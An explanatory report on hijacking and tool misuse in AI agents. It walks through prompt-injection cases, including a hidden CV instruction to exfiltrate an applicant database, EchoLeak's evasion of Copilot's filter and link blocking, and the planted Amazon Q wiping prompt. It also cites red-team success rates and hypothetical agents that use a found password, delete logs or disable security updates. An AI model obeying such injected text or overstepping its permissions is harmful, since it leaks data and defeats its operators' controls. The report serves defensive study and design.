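# Security and Oversight Requirements for Goal Hijacking and Tool Misuse in Agentic AI

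## How AI agents are hijacked and misuse their tools

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model plans steps and carries them out through tools, without a person approving each one. A tool is any software function the agent can call, such as sending email, querying a database or running code. Companies use agents to answer customers, process invoices, write software and screen job applicants. "Agentic AI" refers to a single agent or several working together.

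People who write security rules for AI agents are concerned about goal hijacking, in which an attacker changes what an agent is trying to do, and tool misuse, in which an agent does harm with a tool it has permission to use, whether or not an attacker caused it. An agent that goes wrong can take a harmful action itself, such as sending money, before anyone has reviewed it, whereas a chatbot that goes wrong gives a bad answer that somebody may or may not act on. Governments and industry bodies have responded with advice, standards and laws, most of which depend on a few ideas about how agents work and why they fail.

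### The agent loop

*Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools. The model only produces text. The scaffolding, which is ordinary code, assembles the model's input, runs the tools and returns the results to the model.

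A run begins when a user gives the agent a task. The scaffolding combines the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and the user's request into one text. The model reads this text and plans a step, usually a request to call one tool with particular inputs. The scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the text. The model then rereads the whole text and either calls another tool or finishes. An agent may go through this loop twice or several hundred times.

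*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) divides the same process into five functions: planning, calling external tools, carrying out intermediate steps without approval, changing something outside the system, and adjusting the plan based on the results. It treats tool calling as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

Much of the security problem comes from the text that tools return to the model. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a joint publication by the cyber security agencies of five countries, points out that this text can contain instructions. When an agent searches the web or opens an email, the model receives a stranger's writing in the same text as the user's request.

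### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

A language model processes messages, tool calls and tool results as one stream of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Special markers in the stream show where each message starts and who sent it. These markers are in principle enough to identify the source of every message, but Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, found that every model they tested also relied on less dependable cues, such as the style of a passage or the formatting around it. Text in a tool result could therefore pass for a user's request if it resembled one, even in recent models such as Claude Opus 5. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) had earlier used the term "role confusion" for this effect, in which text that imitates a role gains that role's authority.

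Prompt injection is text that an AI model wrongly treats as an instruction. An attacker can put the text in a user message (direct prompt injection) or in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email (indirect prompt injection). Indirect injection requires no access to the agent.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's data so that the database never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C warns that the comparison misleads people into expecting an equally clean fix. A language model has no such separation, because inside it, he writes, "there is only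 ever 'next token'". He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate prompt injection.

Developers partly protect models from hijacking by training them on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above any in a tool result. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes the hierarchy, though, as a training objective, "not an architectural guarantee". Edelman and colleagues trained one open model to resist injections that imitate a user's style, but it remained vulnerable to injections that imitate formatting. They had more success with detection, using a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations to identify passages that the model has attributed to the wrong sender. In their tests, it separated clean from manipulated conversations almost perfectly. The classifier needs access to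 the model's internals, which a company renting a model over the internet normally lacks.

### A recruitment agent, step by step

An employer might give its recruitment agent tools to read CVs, query the applicant database and send email. Nannini and colleagues list an applicant tracking system, an HR database and email among the systems that recruitment agents typically use.

1. A recruiter asks the agent to rank the applicants for a post and invite the best five to interview.
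2. The model requests the CVs and the scaffolding fetches them. One CV contains text that a human reader cannot see. It tells the agent to rank this candidate first and to mail the applicant database to an outside address.
3. The hidden text now sits in the same stream as the recruiter's request. If the model treats it as an instruction, the candidate goes to the top of the list.
4. The model requests a query for all applicants' records. The agent's account has the right to run that query, so the database returns them.
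5. The model requests an email containing the records. The agent's account may write to anyone, so the mail system sends it.

The log shows the recruitment agent reading CVs, querying the database and sending email, as it does every day. The sequence involved no software failure or stolen password.

| Harm | Permission that makes it possible | What would block or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate comes first | Authority to set the ranking after reading text the applicant wrote | A recruiter who compares the ranking with the visible CVs |
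| The agent collects everyone's records | Query access to the whole applicant database | A database account that covers only the application in hand |
| The records leave the company | Freedom to send any content to any address | Fixed message templates, or human approval of each message |

The leak needs all three tools, so removing any one of them would stop it. The false ranking needs only access to the CVs and the authority to rank them, both of which the agent needs to do its job. A partial limit might not stop the leak. For example, an employer might let the agent write only to addresses in the applicant database, but the attacker could still receive the data because the attacker is an applicant.

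Some job applicants hide text in their CVs. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) found hidden injected text in about 1% of 196,682 CVs from the recruitment software company hireEZ. More than 90% of those injections contained no instruction, only material such as extra skills to attract a keyword match, so fewer than about 200 of the CVs contained explicit instructions to the AI. The hidden keywords distort the agent's evidence without changing its goal, so a filter that looks for commands would miss them.

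*Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools* (Kingery, 2026), a Duke University account of the study, reports that the number of such CVs rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Part of that growth reflects a larger volume of applications, since the share of CVs with hidden text fell slightly in the most recent year. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test whether the hidden text changed any hiring outcome, so the study measures only attempts. Some applicants may have unknowingly used a template that already contained the text.

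### Four different failures

The recruitment case combines an attacker, a diverted goal and a harmful use of tools. These can occur separately, and they need different remedies.

Goal hijacking requires an attacker who changes what the agent is working towards, as the CV did. Attackers are not always criminals. Alibaba Cloud sent AI agents prompts seeking local data and operating instructions as an anti-abuse measure, and promised in December 2026 to stop (The Hacker News, *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents*, 2026). Security researchers also look for such weaknesses. In July 2026, four teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days. Their targets ranged from the browser agent Claude for Chrome to an agent's stored memory (Constantin, *AI agent security*, 2026).

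An attacker can also make an agent misuse its tools without changing its original task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has write access across the file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent installs the patch and then deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to, even though the insider is not in the IT group that should control them. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, puts goal hijacking and tool misuse in separate categories for agents, but one attack can involve both.

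An agent can misuse its tools without any attacker if somebody specifies the task badly or the agent misreads it. In another of the agencies' examples, an organisation tells an agent to maximise a system's uptime, and the agent disables security updates because they require reboots. Researchers call it specification gaming when an agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. A prompt injection filter would not prevent this, since every instruction came from the rightful user.

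The remaining failure is an agent overstepping limits that nobody told it to cross. Suppose the recruitment agent cannot open a locked personnel file, finds a manager's password in an old email and uses it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) calls this kind of event a "control incident", defined as significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise the explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures an operator has imposed. (The document uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what most other sources call AI.) Its examples include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised contact with outside parties. The agencies count actions that result from a prompt injection as instructed, because an adversary directed them. The definition therefore covers a recruitment agent that mails out the applicant database unprompted and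 against company policy, but not one that does so because it was hijacked.

A badly specified task is harder to distinguish from an overstepped limit, mainly because the US definition includes implicit limits. If the organisation in the uptime example had assumed that security updates would stay on, one could call the agent's action either a literal reading of the goal or a breach of an unstated policy.

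### Confused deputies and least privilege

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its greater rights on their behalf. The job candidate in the example has the right to submit a CV and perhaps to receive a reply, but uses the agent's right to read everybody's file. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a larger version, in which an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs record these as the actions of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

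David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which engineers can repair. If he is right, the designer has to assume that some injection will eventually succeed and ask how much damage it could do. In the worst case, he estimates, an attacker could do anything that direct access to the agent's tools would allow. An employer can apply this by asking whether it would give every applicant a login to its database and mailbox.

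He also passes on a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. While reading a CV, the recruitment agent should therefore be able to do no more than the applicant could. In practice, one component reads each CV and returns a score in a fixed format, and another, which never receives the CV's text, handles the database and the email. The applicant could still inflate the score but could no longer gain access to the mailbox.

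Least privilege, a more general principle that long predates AI, means giving an agent only the access its task needs. The agencies give everyday examples of violations, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings or an email assistant that can write to any inbox. The agencies also recommend checking permission at each request instead of once at start-up, and using credentials that expire when the job ends. OWASP adds the principle of least agency, which limits the agent's autonomy to what the task needs.

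Least privilege cannot remove access that the task requires, so human oversight is also needed. Mintz (2026), a law firm advising employers on prompt injection in hiring tools, recommends restricting the tools' access and requiring confirmation before any sensitive action, but it calls meaningful human review the single most important safeguard. David C puts more weight on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model produces. His emphasis looks right for the database leak, since an account with narrower permissions would stop it even if nobody noticed the attack. No such restriction exists for the false ranking, so someone has to look at the CVs.

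### Telling an agent not to delete files

Suppose a developer writes "do not delete files" in the system prompt. The model receives this instruction in the same stream of text as everything else it reads. A well-trained model will usually follow it, but later text, including text an attacker wrote to override the instruction, can change what the model does.

If the developer instead removes the delete function, the model can still request that a file be deleted, but nothing will happen, however the attacker words the instructions, because the scaffolding has no such function to run. Nannini and colleagues argue for this approach in the context of EU law, saying that the limits on an agent's privileges should be placed outside the model.

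Withholding one function, such as file deletion, is not always enough, because an agent that can run code can probably delete files that way, and an agent that can write to a file can overwrite its contents. The developer therefore has to restrict the account the agent uses as well as its list of tools. Mistakes in those restrictions also matter, since NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations.

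Written instructions remain useful, and both sets of agencies recommend them alongside enforced limits. A clear statement of scope makes the agent less likely to misunderstand its limits, and gives investigators a written record to compare with its conduct afterwards.

### Kinds of rule, and who has to follow them

The requirements for agents differ a good deal in legal force. An organisation may ignore voluntary guidance without penalty. The October 2026 practices are voluntary, although CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) called them the US government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the closed environments where developers test models. A customer can still write such guidance into a contract, and the supplier must then follow it.

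A certifiable standard sets requirements that an independent auditor can check before issuing a certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, is the main example. Adopting it is voluntary, and a certificate does not by itself prove compliance with any law.

The European Commission requests harmonised standards from the European standards bodies. Authorities presume that a company following such a standard meets the legal requirements it covers, but only after the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company may choose not to follow the standard, but must then demonstrate compliance itself. In early 2026, Nannini and colleagues surveyed the standards planned for the EU's AI Act and found that those on cybersecurity and human oversight were still working drafts, due to be completed in the last quarter of the year.

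Binding law applies whether or not a company has agreed to it, and authorities can penalise a breach. The AI Act does not define agents, but it regulates AI systems, which include agents. Its strictest requirements for these systems apply to the uses it lists as high-risk, such as recruitment.

The Act divides its duties between providers and deployers. The provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A software firm that sells the recruitment agent is the provider, and an employer that uses it to fill posts is the deployer. An employer that builds an agent for its own use can be both. The company that made the underlying language model is often a third party, with separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose AI model.

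Control over the agent's permissions is divided in a way that only partly matches these legal roles. The software firm decides which tools the recruitment agent can have, but the employer usually decides which database account and mailbox to connect to them. An employer may therefore give the agent access to every applicant's file, even if the firm designed the product carefully.

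## How often hijacking succeeds in tests

Researchers measure how often attacks on an agent succeed by running them, because nobody can work this out from a model's design. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that make the agent do what the attacker wants. Published rates range from zero to more than 80%, and two tests of the same product have differed by almost that much. A rate therefore means little without the conditions of the test, above all whether the attackers could adapt to the model and how many tries they had.

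### The January 2025 tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* in January 2025. It describes experiments in AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates four settings (Workspace, Travel, Slack and Banking), each with its own tools. In every scenario, a user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the agent then encounters data containing an attack that directs it to a malicious task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task.

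The agents ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released in October 2024, which was then one of the best models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. CAISI fixed bugs in the existing scenarios and added malicious tasks with more serious consequences, such as running a program from an untrusted address, sending a user's files to a stranger in bulk, or emailing a phishing link to everyone the user was due to meet. The agents frequently carried out the added tasks.

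The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks specifically for this model, using a random subset of the Workspace tasks. On the Workspace tasks they had held back, the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Both rates are for the same model, so the lower one reflects an older attack rather than a better-protected agent. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that an attacker does not need detailed knowledge of the target system.

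Repeating an attack also raised its success rate, because a model's output varies from run to run and an attack that fails once may succeed on another try. When CAISI attempted each of five malicious tasks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. Rates differed widely between tasks, and the average gave equal weight to sending a stranger a harmless email and to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. CAISI therefore recommends looking at each task's rate alongside the damage the task would do.

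### A public competition against 13 models

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition to hijack AI agents, with $40,000 in prizes and backing from the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded, and every model failed at least once.

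The 41 scenarios covered tool-calling agents, coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen. In each scenario, participants could insert text in only one place, such as an email or a code comment. The organisers disguised the models' names so that participants would not all pick the same target. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final message.

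The concealment rule makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it well enough in roughly half of those, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. The rate for Kimi K2 was 4.8%. Anthropic's models had the lowest rates, at 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. General ability did not explain the differences. For example, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score about the same on a well-known test of scientific knowledge. Dziemian and colleagues think that a developer's training methods matter more.

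A model with a low attack success rate can still be vulnerable in many scenarios. Opus 4.5's rate was 0.5%, but participants found at least one working attack on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. They found at least one on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The 0.5% also isn't directly comparable with CAISI's 81%, so the difference doesn't show that agents had become 160 times safer. CAISI reported the success rate of its best finished attack, whereas the competition counted every attempt, including participants' early experiments. Some of the competition's conditions made attacks easier than in real use. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which real attackers seldom do, and the organisers had asked the developers to switch off the filters that normally protect some of these models. Attacks were harder in one respect,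 because participants had only one turn in which to succeed.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models to test whether they transfer. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests that such attacks exploit weaknesses that models share in how they follow instructions. An attacker therefore need not have practised on the particular model that a company deploys.

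### Rates for the models of 2026

Developers reported much lower rates in 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack in 129 scenarios succeeded against browser agents running Claude Opus 5. In a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic called the model its most robust to date on an external benchmark for indirect injection.

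*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. If those scores are the shares of attacks resisted, about one indirect attack in 35 succeeded. The indirect figure matters more for an agent that reads strangers' emails or CVs.

As a statistical rule of thumb, if no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 129 scenarios the limit is about 2.3%, and it applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside test commissioned by Anthropic found no successful attacks on Claude Code, its programming agent, in 72 scenarios run ten times each, but that a researcher's targeted attack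 then succeeded about 60–80% of the time on a small sample. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI developer Reflection gives results for both fixed and adaptive attacks on the same model, Beam, which is open-weight (anyone can download and run it). A fixed attack, which used the same template for every model, succeeded in 3.1% of episodes on one benchmark and 3.6% on another. Gray Swan separately ran an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts per scenario and change its approach as it went. Individual attempts rarely worked, but the attacker found a working attack in most scenarios.

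Automated attackers may soon set the standard for such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes one that the company trained partly because its latest models had "saturated" the common robustness tests, meaning that the tests could no longer separate good models from better ones. According to OpenAI figures cited in InternetUA's *OpenAI створила ШІ-хакера для пошуку вразливостей* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%, so a model that resists human testers may still be vulnerable to an automated attacker.

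### What repetition does to a small rate

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 1% chance and 100 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
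| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The attempts can come from many different people. The study of CVs from hireEZ implied that at most about one CV in 1,000 contained explicit instructions to the AI, so an employer that receives 10,000 CVs might face up to ten such attempts. If ten applicants each tried once, with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 10%.

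Real attempts are often not independent, partly because targets differ. If an attack always works on one agent in a hundred and never on the rest, its average success rate is 1%, but an attacker who tries it 100 times on a resistant agent will fail every time. The formula therefore overstates the risk to that agent.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The rate at 100 attempts was probably lower because attacks almost never worked in some scenarios and worked quickly in others. CAISI's five tasks showed a similar pattern. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to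 only 80% with 25, although 25 independent attempts at 57% would almost always have included a success.

Earlier attempts can also help later ones succeed, so attempts are not always independent. An attacker who sees how the agent responds can improve the next attempt, and one who has found a reliable attack can reuse it on other people's agents. In the competition, successes accumulated at a fairly steady pace for every model, so participants did not seem to be running out of ideas. A defender can make later attempts harder by blocking a sender after a suspicious message, though this helps less when the attacker can use many accounts.

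### Defences that rely on recognising an attack

Developers can train a model to ignore injected instructions, remind it to do so in the system prompt, or use a filter to check its inputs for attacks. All of these depend on a model recognising hostile text, so they lower the success rate but do not rule out an attack.

Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* reports how often attacks succeeded with and without the company's safeguard filters. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each environment and adapted as it went. Against Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded without safeguards, 7.6% with the older safeguards and 1.4% with the improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%. The improved safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, while the older ones stopped few.

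Filters did less well in a harder test. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface succeeded on the first attempt 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts on the same model failed. A model's rate in one setting is therefore a poor guide to its rate in another.

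Tests need to measure lost usefulness as well as security, because an agent that does nothing is perfectly secure. Reflection measured both for a short addition to the system prompt that told the agent to treat tool results as data and ignore any instructions in them. It ran 11 open-weight models in its own agent software, with and without the addition, on versions of two benchmarks that it calls MirrorDojo and MirrorDyn. The table shows results for six of the models. Usefulness is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed when not under attack.

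| Model | MirrorDojo: attack success (without → with) | MirrorDojo: change in usefulness (points) | MirrorDyn: attack success (without → with) | MirrorDyn: change in usefulness (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% → 1.1% | 0.0 | 45.4% → 4.6% | 0.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% → 5.2% | −1.1 | 38.6% → 11.6% | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% → 0.5% | +2.0 | 10.0% → 0.7% | −5.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% → 0.0% | −5.2 | 17.0% → 0.5% | +1.7 |
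| Beam | 3.1% → 0.3% | −1.0 | 3.6% → 0.0% | +1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.2% → 0.0% | −3.4 |

Adding an instruction of a few sentences prevented most of the successful attacks, with little loss in performance on ordinary tasks. MirrorDyn has only 60 ordinary tasks, so each is worth about 1.7 percentage points, and even the largest change was only three tasks. The result is limited because the attack used a fixed message and did not try to get around the new instruction. The *Beam Model Technical Report* acknowledges this limit. Gray Swan's adaptive tests of Beam used different agent software, so they do not establish how well the instruction would work against a determined attacker.

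Another model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, had an attack success rate of only 1.2% on MirrorDojo, but it completed just 61% of the ordinary tasks there and 22% of those on MirrorDyn. It appeared secure partly because it sometimes failed to act at all. It is harder to isolate how much security training reduces performance on ordinary tasks, because developers change many other things between models.

### Restrictions outside the model

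Because some attacks worked across many models, Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training alone will not be enough. They call for designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering its actions.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a design that derives the agent's steps from the user's request alone, so that text the agent reads later cannot add new ones. Ordinary code then checks each tool call against rules about where data may go. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with provable security, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. Microsoft has developed a related system called FIDES, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. FIDES uses information flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it can go.

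CaMeL's seven-point loss is larger than any in the table above, although the comparison is inexact because the tests used different models and software. In return, if the rules are right and the code enforces them, an attacker cannot get a forbidden tool call through by trying repeatedly. Repeated attempts can still succeed against whatever the rules allow, such as the recruitment agent's scoring of CVs, so filters and training are still useful there.

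### What "appropriate" security can mean

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity. That cannot sensibly mean immunity to prompt injection, because every model in the competition failed at least once, and some attacks in broader tests succeeded even against the much stronger models of 2026. Anthropic, whose models have had some of the best results, wrote in its account of browser defences that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem".

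A more workable way to read these rates is to start from the damage a successful injection could do, which follows David C's advice to plan for one. The recruitment agent might face a 10% chance that one of ten hostile CVs gets through. That may be tolerable if the worst outcome is an undeserved interview, which a recruiter can catch. If the agent could lose every applicant's records, the risk is not tolerable, and lowering the chance to 1% with a better filter would hardly be enough. The employer would have to restrict the agent's permissions instead.

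To judge the remaining risk, a deployer should ask for results from tests in which attackers adapted to the system and had many attempts, including the share of scenarios in which any attempt worked. The tests should also cover the agent with the tools and filters it will have in use, since attack success rates for Opus 4.6 ranged from zero to 78.6% depending on the setting. No common method for such tests exists yet. In January 2026, NIST asked for proposals on measuring agent security to inform its voluntary guidelines, according to its *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*.

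A good test result can soon become outdated, even if the model stays the same. A better attack raised the hijacking success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. A company that relies on a test to show that its security is appropriate therefore needs to repeat the test when new attacks appear, as well as when it changes the model or gives the agent another tool.

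## The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

Before a company can test its agent, it has to decide which attacks to test for and which controls it expects to stop them. One widely used starting point is the Top 10 list for AI agents, which the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) first published in December 2025. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* describes OWASP as an online community, led by a non-profit foundation, whose Top 10 lists have become a common baseline in security programmes.

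More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the list, according to OWASP's launch announcement (2025). A review board that included people from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute then evaluated it. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) also names reviewers from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Cisco. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) lists the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, JPMorgan and Airbus among the participants in a public consultation. The list remains unofficial, voluntary guidance, even though public bodies were involved.

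The ten categories are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, where ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative, and come with examples and recommended controls. LatticeFlow's *OWASP / Agentic Top 10* restates the recommendations as 41 controls for auditors, and the controls below follow that version.

### Agent goal hijack (ASI01)

The first category covers attackers who replace an agent's goal outright and those who only influence how it chooses its next task. Sotiropoulos says they can hide the new goal in PDFs, emails, retrieved documents or another agent's output. In one of his scenarios, an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarise an email thread. The thread contains a hidden request for the full conversation and earlier attachments, and the agent sends them out of the company.

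He adapted the scenario from EchoLeak, a real flaw in Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs discovered. The attacker only had to send an email to someone in the target company. When that person later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material, and hidden text in the email told it to put that material into a web address. The victim did not have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, describes how the attack got past several defences:

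- Microsoft's prompt injection filter did not recognise the email as an attack.
- Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but missed links written in a less common format.
- Copilot's security policy blocked unknown domains, so the attack used a Microsoft Teams service on an approved domain, which passed the request on to the attacker's server.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft finished the patch in May, and the researchers published their report on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim rated its severity 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild and customers did not need to do anything.

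LatticeFlow lists four controls against goal hijacking:

- Pass all natural-language input, including messages from other agents, through injection safeguards before it can affect plans or tool calls.
- Fix the agent's goals and permitted actions in its system prompt, and require human approval to change them.
- Before any action that departs from the original task, get confirmation from a person, a policy engine or the platform's guardrails.
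- Record the agent's normal behaviour and raise an alert when its goals or its pattern of tool use change.

The first control depends partly on recognising hostile text, which Microsoft's filter failed to do. The third control could have stopped EchoLeak, but only if Microsoft had treated loading a web address as an action that needed confirmation.

### Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02)

The second category covers tool misuse with or without an attacker. Its causes include ambiguous requests and careless delegation as well as injected instructions.

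In Sotiropoulos's example, a tool accepts commands in ordinary language, such as a request to clean up old items and summarise the result. An attacker supplies input that makes the agent treat valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its email tool to send the summary and the affected data to an outsider. The agent has permission for every step. Fidelis Security gives a simpler example of a support bot that should only look up orders but can also issue refunds because its access token allows it.

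OWASP cites a real incident involving Amazon Q Developer, an AI programming assistant. In July 2025 an attacker used an access token to add malicious code to the open-source repository for the assistant's Visual Studio Code extension. JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes a prompt in the code that told the agent to wipe the user's computer and cloud resources. Daily Security Review's *Amazon Q Developer Extension Compromised to Include Data-Wiping Commands* dates the change to 13 July and its release, in version 1.84.0, to 17 July. Security researchers reported the problem on 23 July, and Amazon published a corrected version the next day.

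AWS (2025), Amazon's cloud division, explained in its security bulletin that a syntax error had stopped the planted code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' systems. The company replaced the credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

The controls for ASI02 in LatticeFlow's version are more concrete than those for ASI01:

- Give each tool its own limits on access, frequency of use and network destinations, and write them into the authorisation system.
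- Authenticate every tool call, and require a person to approve destructive actions after seeing a preview of what will happen.
- Run tools in a sandbox (an isolated environment) that can contact only approved addresses.
- Use full tool names and fixed versions, so that an attacker cannot substitute a tool with a similar name, and refuse the call if the name is ambiguous.
- Keep logs that nobody can alter, and watch them for unusual sequences of tool calls.

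If the malicious Amazon Q code had run, a sandbox and a cloud account with narrow permissions would have limited the damage, and an approval step might have prevented it. None of these controls would have kept the code out of the release, because the attacker got in through the software's supply chain. OWASP covers supply chain attacks in a separate category, ASI04.

### Where the categories divide

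OWASP distinguishes goal hijacking and tool misuse from three related categories. The table applies all five to the recruitment agent described earlier. The OWASP examples come from Sotiropoulos and his colleagues.

| Category | What sets it apart | OWASP's example | The recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack (ASI01) | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak | A CV tells the agent to rank its author first |
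| Tool misuse (ASI02) | The agent does harm within its permissions | Amazon Q | The agent emails out records it may read |
| Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | The agent acts with authority it should not have | An agent inherits a powerful GitHub token and makes a private repository public | The agent uses a manager's login left over from another task |
| Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | Text becomes running code | Auto-GPT runs a script from a web page and escapes its container | The agent runs a script that came with a CV |
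| Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | Planted content affects later tasks | False content in Gemini's long-term memory distorts its answers weeks later | The agent saves a note to favour one agency's candidates |

These distinctions are useful mainly because the remedies differ. For identity abuse, LatticeFlow recommends credentials that expire with the task and a new permission check at each privileged step. For code execution, it recommends checking code before it runs and running it without administrator rights. Stopping the current run does not remove poisoned memory, so the controls include deleting unverified memories after a set period and keeping earlier copies to restore.

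ASI02 and ASI03 are the hardest categories to tell apart. Fidelis Security treats the support bot as tool misuse (ASI02) because its token permits refunds, but the case could also fall under ASI03 if the bot should never have had that authority. The classification depends on what the company meant to allow, which it may never have written down.

The other five categories are:

- **Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04):** third-party tools, models or updates bring malicious behaviour into the agent.
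- **Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07):** attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents.
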